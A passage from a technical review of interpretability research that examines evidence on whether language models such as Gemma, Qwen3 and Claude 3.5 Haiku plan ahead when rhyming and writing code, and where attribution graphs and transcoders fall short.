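In a September follow-up, he injected random features instead. Most of them also had their greatest effect on the words they most promote at the last token, though the effect was much smaller. The peak's location therefore reflects closeness to the output more than rhyme.

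He then ended the prompt at the line break, so that the models had to write the whole last line, and steered the models at that point. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines but had no visible influence on the rhyme at the end. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about."

With steering, the number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this count is misleading because steered lines often repeated the injected word. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number with that rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

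These experiments could still have missed a plan, because Jacopin selected features by the words they directly promote. Features that are good at making the model say a word immediately may be poor at representing a word for later. He therefore also tested Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and, at every layer, replaced the line-break activation in one poem with that from the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

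This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not store the coming rhyme at the line break. Without patching, the model rhymed with the third line only 28% of the time, so even a complete transfer of the rhyme might not have exceeded that rate, but 11 lines is less than 1%. The activations did differ between the poems, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

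### The heads that carry the rhyme

For Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ranked heads in the relevant layers by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and the top three directed at least 95% of their attention there. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads with those from the other prompt had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

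Ma and Rui used a stricter experiment to isolate the path through these heads. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the unmodified prompt and inserted just those outputs. Inserting the outputs of five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best layer. Using random heads or heads that attend to the comma had no effect.

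The 90% figure is rough because it depends on the same five pairs of prompts. Adding more heads lowered the success rate, to 32% with fifteen, so the percentages don't measure how much each group of heads contributes. They do show that a small group is enough to move most of the rhyme information.

The two heads that Maar and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 9B handle the next step, from the end of the first line into the second. After the line about "reddish brick", the model normally continues "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick". Steering it at the line break towards rhymes with "rain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". The continuations differ from their first word, before the rhyme.

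Maar and colleagues measured the score for "sun" minus the score for "every", which was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. They then removed the steering and set only the two heads' outputs to their values under steering. The difference rose to 4.61, which recovers 89% of the change. Across four couplets, the two heads recovered between 59% and 93%. These results show the same rhyme information influencing a word before the rhyme, but the percentages don't describe an average word, because Maar and colleagues chose points in the line where steering had a large effect.

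Jacopin's candidate in Gemma 2 2B is an attention head in layer 21. Just before the model writes the poem's last word, this head directs 32% of its attention to "about", the word that sets the rhyme, which fits a late lookup well. Steering at "about" reduces this share to 27%. But the measurement comes from one prompt and records only a change in attention, which attribution graphs can't explain because they freeze attention patterns. It doesn't show that this head alone determines the rhyme.

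This kind of lookup requires the model to know how words sound, although it has only read text. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied this in Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a linear probe to identify which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains, using only the word's embedding. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, versus 42% for a probe trained on random embeddings. The probe's weights gave them a direction for each sound. When they subtracted the direction for the vowel in "leet" and added the one for the vowel in "bed", the model tended to offer rhymes with the new vowel. They also found a head in layer 12 that attends to the word the model has to rhyme with and promotes similar-sounding tokens. In a patching test, this head had more than twice the effect of any other. The vowel directions form a pattern that partly matches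 phoneticians' vowel chart, which is based on the human mouth.

### Whether models with one billion parameters plan

In models with one billion parameters, changing the last word of a line changes the rhyme, but changing the line break does not. A late lookup like Qwen3's, which reads the rhyme from the last word, explains both results. The head that McLaughlin and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B shows that the model has the parts for such a lookup, although their prompts asked for a list of rhyming words, not a poem.

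Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Because "brick" and "trick" rhyme, the sound of "brick" meets Maar and colleagues' looser definition of forward planning. Under Ma and Rui's definition, the last word can also count as a planning site. Both definitions therefore classify some models as planning when they only retain the prompt and use it late. Small models plan by these definitions, but that doesn't mean they select a rhyme before writing the line.

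A model could have a plan even if the experiments find no effect at the line break. It could form the plan at the last word, in layers above those that represent the sound, or spread it over several positions. Steering or patching the last word would then change both the sound and the plan, so the experiments couldn't separate them. Showing that small models choose earlier words to suit the rhyme would be better evidence that they plan.

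### Does the line prepare for its rhyme?

To test this, Maar and colleagues took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed "trick", and let the model complete the line without seeing the first line. If the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, the model should produce "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance. For comparison, they counted how often the completions ended in a word from the other rhyme families.

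Every model did better than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where the words "bathed in a golden" make "light" very likely even without the first line.

Theme probably explains some of the result for ordinary lines. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to produce a second line about darkness or stars, where "bright" is a natural ending even if the model didn't plan it. The steered lines are better evidence because the text of the first line stays the same. But the steering vector is an average over words such as "night" and "light", so it may carry some of their shared meaning along with their sound.

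Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3. Their test also had the model fill in a missing last word, but under different conditions.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model fills the gap | Off | On |
| Comparison | Chance rate of other rhymes | The original line, with the same steering |
| Result | Above chance in every model | Little or no advantage for the steered line |

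The two results can both be true. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering keeps pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues remove that push, so the wording is the only clue left and even slight preparation can show up. Their test is more sensitive, but passing it requires less planning. A model that retrieves the rhyme three words before the end can write "a golden light" and pass, even if it wrote the first half of the line without representing any rhyme.

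The regeneration test is thus reasonable evidence that small models choose some words to suit the rhyme, but it doesn't show that they do so from the start of the line. Its scores also rise with a model's general ability to rhyme, so a larger model may score higher without planning further ahead.

Maar and colleagues also tested planning one word ahead, using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". They calculated steering vectors from 13 questions per noun and applied them near the end of a question. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the answer "heart" more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". Articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

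This looks like backward planning, but a simpler explanation is possible. In every pair, one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a", so the steering vector could contain information about the article itself and change it without going through the noun. Pairs of nouns with the same article would have helped separate the two effects.

In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B, a steering vector changed the verb but not the supposed plan for the number that followed. The questions were of the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". When the right answer was 1 and the researchers steered towards 3, the verb changed from "is" to "are" in 53% of cases, but the number never changed to 3.

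The evidence for a plan was better in the opposite direction, from 3 to 1. For the question about keys, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When Maar and colleagues supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the change in the number. But on average, steering in this direction changed the number in only 9% of cases, so this question was unusually favourable.

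### Contradictions that remain

Size does not explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, but the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Both models that use it are from Google, whose tokenizer separates a comma from the following line break, while the Qwen3 and Llama 3 tokenizers merge the two into one token. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate the two but don't use the line break. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so the result for Gemma 2 9B comes from experiments by Maar and colleagues.

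Jacopin's April paper also reports that six methods that don't use transcoder steering, including steering vectors and activation patching, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Simple steering worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but they counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, while Jacopin required one particular word to become the model's top prediction. They also steered at the word that sets the rhyme, whereas he intervened at what he then called the planning site. His correction limits the claim to the six methods as he tested them.

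In September he tried to reproduce the steering results directly. He found that steering cut the rhyme rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, but that weaker steering raised the rate of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points, and he concludes that the method's effect depends on the model family. But he describes steering at a fixed layer, about four-fifths of the way through the model, and reports changes in the overall rhyme rate. Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer, which for the last word was usually a low one, and counted how often the model reached the rhyme they were steering towards. A drop in the overall rhyme rate could mean that steering failed or that it moved the line to another rhyme, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly and his attempt doesn't settle the matter.

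## An automated search for plans in generated code

The experiments on rhyme and grammar all started from a guess about what a model might plan, but it is less obvious what to guess for a computer program. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a partly automatic search that treats every later token of a finished text as a possible plan. The search was run on Google's Gemma 2 2B, mostly on short Python programs.

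Code is a sensible place to look for plans. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes an experiment that removed features from the same model and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features with a very high or very low ratio between the two effects were more likely to concern code or other formal text. However, an effect on later tokens does not by itself show that the model is planning.

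### Two criteria for a plan

The search uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the outputs of Gemma's MLP layers. Suppose the model is about to write the token y_n and will later write y_m. A feature in layer l at an earlier position t counts as planning for y_m if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature points towards y_m. To check this, one converts the feature's decoder vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and y_m has to be among the highest (the top ten in the published cases).
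- **Precursor influence:** for some strength α, subtracting α times the decoder vector from the residual stream at layer l and position t changes the next token y_n, changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and removes y_m from the text.

If a feature meets the first criterion but has an effect only just before the model writes y_m, it counts as improvisation.

Precursor influence roughly combines the forward and backward planning of Hanna and Ameisen, but it is easier to satisfy. They require the planned word to cause a context that prepares for it, while precursor influence requires only that the planned word change the wording in some way.

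The test's three parts also overlap, because changing the next token usually changes the ones after it. If a closing bracket replaces a comma, everything that would have followed the comma disappears, whether or not the feature influenced it. A stricter test would restore the original next token and check whether y_m still fails to appear. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with Haiku when they kept the line fixed up to "starving".

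### Narrowing the search

A full search would test every feature in every layer at every position. For a 100-token prompt, Nainani and colleagues put the total at about 4.2 million tests (26 layers × 16,000 features × 100 positions). The correct product is about 42 million, so their shortcuts save more work than they state.

The pipeline first finds a circuit for one predicted token. Like the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, it estimates each feature's effect from gradients. If a is the feature's activation and m is the probability of the predicted token, the estimated change in m from removing the feature is

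$$\widehat{IE} = -\frac{a}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{(1-k/N)\,a}, \qquad N = 10 .$$

The pipeline averages the gradient over ten points as the activation falls to zero. It then collects the feature positions (one feature at one token) with the largest effects until these recover at least 60% of the original prediction when all other features are set to zero. This takes 20,000 to 30,000 feature positions, far too many to inspect by hand.

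The next step keeps only features that point towards a token the model later generates, and groups them by target token into clusters averaging about 50 features. To avoid testing each feature separately, the pipeline subtracts all the decoder vectors in a cluster at once, at several strengths, and checks for precursor influence.

If a cluster passes, the pipeline works backwards through the positions where the cluster is active, suppressing one feature at a time until the criterion fails. The last feature whose suppression still removes y_m marks the earliest moment of planning. Finally, the pipeline checks the remaining features for improvisation. The experiments took about 250 GPU-hours, 240 of them for steering clusters.

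### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues first tried the couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned "rabbit". The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line.

They then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features pointing towards "habit" had an effect only at the end. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining sound and theme when it reached the last word.

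This fits Jacopin's finding that the same model does not use a rhyme stored at the line break. It seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who steered the rhymes of Gemma 2 models, but they steered towards a family of rhymes, while this search looks for particular words. A feature for the sound "-it" would fail the first criterion unless "habit" were among its top tokens. So the search is evidence against an early plan to write "habit", but it could easily miss a plan to rhyme.

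### Planning in short programs

The programming tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python exercises with tests. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved. They labelled 13 of these as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36.

One task is to sort a list of pairs, such as ("English", 88), by the second value. The model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` means the second value because Python counts from zero. When the model is about to write the comma after `marks`, a layer-0 feature at "sorted" has "1" as its top token. Suppressing this feature makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. `sorted(marks)` is valid Python, but it sorts by subject name and fails the tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because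 it plans to write "1" eight tokens later.

In another task, the model has to write code to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. It correctly writes `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. When the model is about to write the first bracket, the pipeline finds a feature that points towards the "2" in `n + 2`. With this feature suppressed, the model writes `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which is wrong because it adds only one ball per layer. The earliest such feature is again in layer 0, at the word "find" in the task description, 162 tokens before the bracket.

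A third task is to form the largest number from a list of digits, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 321. The model begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before this, a layer-17 feature associated with "sort" is active. Suppressing it makes the model write a loop that finds the largest single digit, which would return 3 instead of 321.

### Cases without a clear label

Nainani and colleagues use the label "can't say" in two situations. In the first, the future token already appears in the input, so a feature pointing towards it might only reflect that earlier occurrence. In a task about divisible numbers, for example, features point towards "for" before the model writes it, but the prompt also contains "for". In the second, steering produces nonsense. For example, when they suppressed features pointing towards a minus sign in the largest-number task, the model wrote rows of quotation marks.

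They exclude these cases from their counts, which makes the share of planning hard to interpret. It is 54% of the 24 labelled tasks but 22% of all 60. If every unlabelled task involved planning, the share of all 60 would be 82%.

The exclusions probably also bias the labelled tasks towards plans for tokens that are new to the text. Programs often reuse names, brackets and numbers from the task description, and the first rule excludes plans for any of these.

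A single label per task also hides variation within tasks. The tetrahedral task is labelled "can't say" when the model is about to write `else`, but planning a few tokens later, when it is about to write the bracket. The largest-number task also appears in both categories. Nainani and colleagues report that the model switches between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, but they don't explain how they combined these labels into one per task.

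### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but the planning tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to planning. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score on both groups doesn't show whether they are equally hard, because the researchers kept only tasks it had solved.

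The base model does seem to have plans of its own, including some bad ones. In the tetrahedral task, it had features pointing towards the correct "2" and others pointing towards a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula `1 + 2(n-1)`. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. This is better evidence than most of the suppression results, since random damage would rarely fix a program. But the wrong formula needs a minus sign, so a general push against minus signs might have been enough to prevent it.

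In the largest-number task, the base model favoured "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the sorting plan in the instruction-tuned model produced the same failed program. Nainani and colleagues conclude from such cases that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan. This fits Maar and colleagues' finding that base models also showed signs of planning rhymes, though instruction-tuned models generally scored higher.

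### Is a feature at "find" a plan?

In the tetrahedral case, the feature active at "find" can't represent a decision to use this formula. At that word, Gemma has processed only a standard introduction and the words "Write a function to find". The phrase "nth tetrahedral number" comes afterwards, and the model cannot attend to later tokens. The divisible-numbers task begins with exactly the same words, so the feature must be active there too, with the same strength, although that program has no `n + 2`.

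Yet it meets both criteria. Nainani and colleagues do not present their definitions as complete, and they list four assumptions that limit where the definitions apply:

1. If a model is planning a later token, the circuit for the next token contains features related to it.
2. A feature with that token among its top tokens raises its score, or represents it.
3. A plan affects the tokens in between.
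4. Subtracting a feature suppresses the concept it represents.

This is a fair answer to the objection that the criteria miss some kinds of planning. But the "find" case suggests that the second assumption can fail, and other work gives reasons to expect such failures in early layers.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly detected the tokens they pointed towards, and boosting them barely made the model more likely to write those tokens. When Arad and colleagues strongly boosted a feature for "primary", the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". They measured the effect on the next token, so their scores don't rule out an effect on later tokens.

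Gemma's design helps explain this. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible outputs, as Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. A layer-0 feature that points towards "2" may therefore help the model recognise a "2" in its input rather than prepare to write one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate vectors for each, they found almost no early features that clearly pointed towards particular output tokens.

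Some matches may also be accidental. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was related to the task. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so if every feature's top ten were random, a circuit of 25,000 feature positions would contain about one match for any given token. The clusters are much larger than this, but a search for the earliest match is especially likely to select an accidental one.

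None of this rules out a plan for "2" later in the prompt, after the model has read what it has to compute. However, the appendix gives the steered token as "1" instead of "2". If that is not a misprint, the case should count as "can't say", since "1" already appears in the code.

### Suppressing a plan or disrupting the text

The fourth assumption matters for every case, because the interventions are strong. The coefficient multiplies each decoder vector in a cluster, so the total change can be much larger than the number suggests. The published examples that count as planning used nearly the same coefficients as those that did not:

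| Task | Token suppressed | Coefficient | Steered output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pairs | 1 | −80 | A closing bracket | Planning |
| Tetrahedral number | 2 | −80 | A simpler, wrong formula | Planning |
| Largest number | sort | −60 | A loop that finds the largest digit | Planning |
| Divisible numbers | for | −80 | Invalid code | Can't say |
| Largest number | - | −80 | Rows of quotation marks | Can't say |
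| Tetrahedral number | ( | −100 | A stream of "the" | Can't say |

Mild disruption from steering is harder to exclude than obvious nonsense. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that suppressing a trait too strongly in Qwen2.5-7B made its text less coherent, and that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict the loss of coherence. In all three planning cases, the steered model wrote a simpler, more common kind of program. It might have done so because it lost a plan, or because the disruption made it fall back on familiar code.

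Subtracting random vectors of the same size at the same positions would help distinguish between these explanations. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar comparison with random features in Qwen3, but Nainani and colleagues don't report one. The sorting case is especially hard to judge because the steered output is a single closing bracket.

The largest-number case is the most convincing of the three. Its feature is in a middle layer, at a point where the model has read the whole task, and the steered model still writes several lines of coherent code. But `sort` comes only two tokens after `digits`, so the plan is about as short as the one for "an accountant".

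## What traced circuits leave out

A circuit can contain only the features that an auxiliary network has learned and the effects that the graph can represent. If it can't capture a model's plan, the graph may look the same as if the model were improvising. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. That estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, and they chose the prompts themselves, so we can't use it as the probability of detecting a plan.

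If graphs rarely reveal plans, failing to find one is only weak evidence against planning. Suppose, for example, that a graph reveals an existing plan a quarter of the time and never shows a plan that isn't there. A researcher who considers planning and improvisation equally likely, and finds no plan in the graph, should still put the probability of planning at 43%. Lindsey and colleagues reason similarly about safety audits. If their method found nothing wrong with a model, they would consider that only very modest evidence that the model is not dangerous.

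### What the features miss

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the largest CLT of their 18-layer research model. The error for Haiku's CLT is 21.7%, although it has three times as many features. Without error terms to correct it, the 18-layer replacement model matched the original's top token on only 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by including only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the 50% figure for the method.

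On narrower tasks the match can be much closer. Mao and colleagues compared the Qwen3 0.6B replacement model with the original on their own memory-management prompts and found the same top token 98.7% of the time. They conclude that poor transcoders can't explain why they found no circuit for extracting facts at that size. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a replacement model can come closer to the original's outputs without becoming easier to trace. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team fine-tuned GPT-2's transcoders to match the whole model's predictions. This reduced the divergence from the original's predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

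Error nodes account for whatever the features miss. They supplied 39% of the traced influence on the output in the CLT graph (replacement score 0.61) and 63% in the per-layer transcoder graph (replacement score 0.37).

If Haiku's CLT had no feature for "rabbit", the plan would be part of the error node at the line break. A researcher would see an edge from that node to the features that output "rabbit", but the node would have no label and no incoming edges, and pruning might remove even the edge. She could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model chose the word at the end of the line. A large error node at a line break is therefore a reason to suspect a plan that the graph doesn't show. Activation patching is a better way to check for one, because it replaces everything at that position, including what the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

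Error nodes sometimes hide almost the whole computation. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model refused a request for password-stealing code. The request was written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They think the text was too unlike the transcoder's training data. The same problem probably makes plans for rare words, or in unusual kinds of verse, harder to find than plans for "rabbit".

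A concept may also be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. A researcher may therefore find a particular planned-word feature in one poem but not in the next, even if the model plans both the same way.

### How well a graph predicts the model

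Features that reconstruct a layer's output well may still respond to changes differently from the layer itself. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts to zero in turn and recorded the effect on later features in the original model. The graphs' influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well. The correlation is somewhat inflated because each intervention used constrained patching over three layers, where direct effects agree with the graph almost automatically.

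Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how it spread. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 would have the same error (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), which suggests that the changes at first differ mainly in direction rather than size.

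Over further layers the directions drift apart gradually, while the sizes can end up far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one. CLTs with more features reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

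For planning, this means we can trust a short link, such as one from a rhyme feature to a "rabbit" feature a few layers later, more than a long chain from the first line to a word in the second. For the same reason, the graph is a poor guide to how strongly a plan affects a distant word.

Interventions in the original model can support a chain, but they test it coarsely. The graph predicts a number for every pair of features, while researchers usually change whole groups of features and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. If it does, a route missing from the graph may still have carried part of the effect, and if it doesn't, other components may have compensated for the change. The published tests on Haiku are therefore good evidence that the "rabbit" features at the line break matter, but weaker evidence for each arrow between them and the output.

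### Steps that a transcoder skips

A CLT can reconstruct every layer perfectly and still misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built network of two MLP layers. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the network computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

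$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d, so e, f, g and h add up to 2 only when both pairs differ, and i is above zero only in that case.

The network needs both steps, but under enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and formed a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph built from this CLT goes directly from the inputs to the answer, although the real network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders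 trained on the same network kept the second step.

A longer write-up of the same work explains why training favours the shortcut. The CLT's sparsity penalty on a feature depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. For a feature with four decoder vectors of length 1, that length is √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when one early feature writes to four layers than when each layer has its own feature. The write-up proposes summing the lengths of the individual decoder vectors instead, but a reader who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

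The evidence that this happens in real language models is less clear. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. But this concentration in early layers is not universal. In training runs described in the joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, the number of active features generally rose from layer to layer before dropping sharply near the end.

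The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the model's output on the same prompt. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and writes "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders show two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The CLT has no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

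The true circuit is unknown, and according to the write-up, the CLT could be the more accurate of the two. But the steering results favour the per-layer account, because steering the verb features had a sensible effect in the original model, including on text it could not have memorised.

If CLTs do skip steps, that can't easily explain why Haiku's graph for the carrot couplet contains a separate rhyme stage between "it" and "rabbit", because the bias removes intermediate steps rather than adding them. A CLT feature also writes only at its own token position, so a single feature cannot replace the whole path from the last word to the line break and on to the ending. The greater risk is that a model works out a plan over several layers at one position and the CLT presents it as an immediate association.

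Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input, with a 1 in each of its first three places, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a single feature for that whole input. One feature is sparser than three, but the network processes that input the same way as any other. Similarly, a transcoder may learn a single feature for a stock phrase that is common in its training data, even if the language model builds the phrase word by word. A researcher could then mistake a short plan for a memorised phrase, or the reverse.

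As a remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, matching the Jacobian removed the false feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary.

### Features that may not belong to the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian test to real models and raised a broader doubt about whether transcoder features are units of the model. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that closely match a neuron's input and output weights. These copies are a minority of the features but account for about half of all feature activity in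 late layers.

In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. The other features also varied more between training runs. Two transcoders with a million features each, which differed only in their random starting values, shared about 22,000 features, roughly half of them neuron copies.

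Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two open CLTs and found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original model.

The other features can still be meaningful despite these results. Olah expects superposition to blur a layer's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder should not match it perfectly. A Jacobian also describes only the effects of very small changes, whereas planning studies make large ones. Transcoders also captured specific concepts that neurons did not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

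Injecting the "green" feature at the line break makes Haiku end a line with "green", even if another transcoder training run would not have produced the same feature. The path from the rhyme to "rabbit" is less certain, because the transcoder could derive "rabbit" differently than the model does. Tracing the same couplet with a second transcoder, trained from different starting values, would show which parts of the circuit depend on the choice of transcoder.

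Transcoders may also break up representations that the model keeps together. Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but the joint report points out that attribution graphs of addition show a collection of lookup features. The same may happen with rhyme. Llama 3.2 1B arranges vowels in a pattern, while Qwen3's transcoders represent a rhyme with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. A graph of these separate features might not show that the model is steering towards a whole family of sounds.

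### Why a head attends where it does

Because attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, they don't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show how the model found that name, which is the main thing to explain in this example.

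The gap matters for planning because a model must carry a plan from the position where it forms to the later position where it is used. The graphs don't show what triggers Haiku's retrieval of a planned word from the line break, or Qwen3's late lookup of a rhyme.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill the gap. An attention head computes a query vector at the position that is looking and a key vector at each position it could look at. The dot product of the two is the attention score. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is

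$$s = (W_Q x_q) \cdot (W_K x_k) = x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K .$$

Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream as a sum of feature vectors v, scaled by their activations a, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)} \left( v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs caused the head to attend there. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, though a few kinds of pair often dominate.

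A researcher also needs to know which heads carried an edge in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t one layer later, head h contributes

$$a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^{T} O_h V_h\, v_s \right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where the matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head copies, and p_s and p_t are the positions of the two features. The calculation works only across a single layer, because the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore place autoencoder features at every layer. The price is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the prompt in question.

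In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method reveals two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking the name as an aunt's. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles, so they copy "Sally" forward.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage by removing the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, and needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that later heads normally take over when earlier ones fail. For the same reason, a model might still produce its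 rhyme when a researcher disables one of the heads that carry it.

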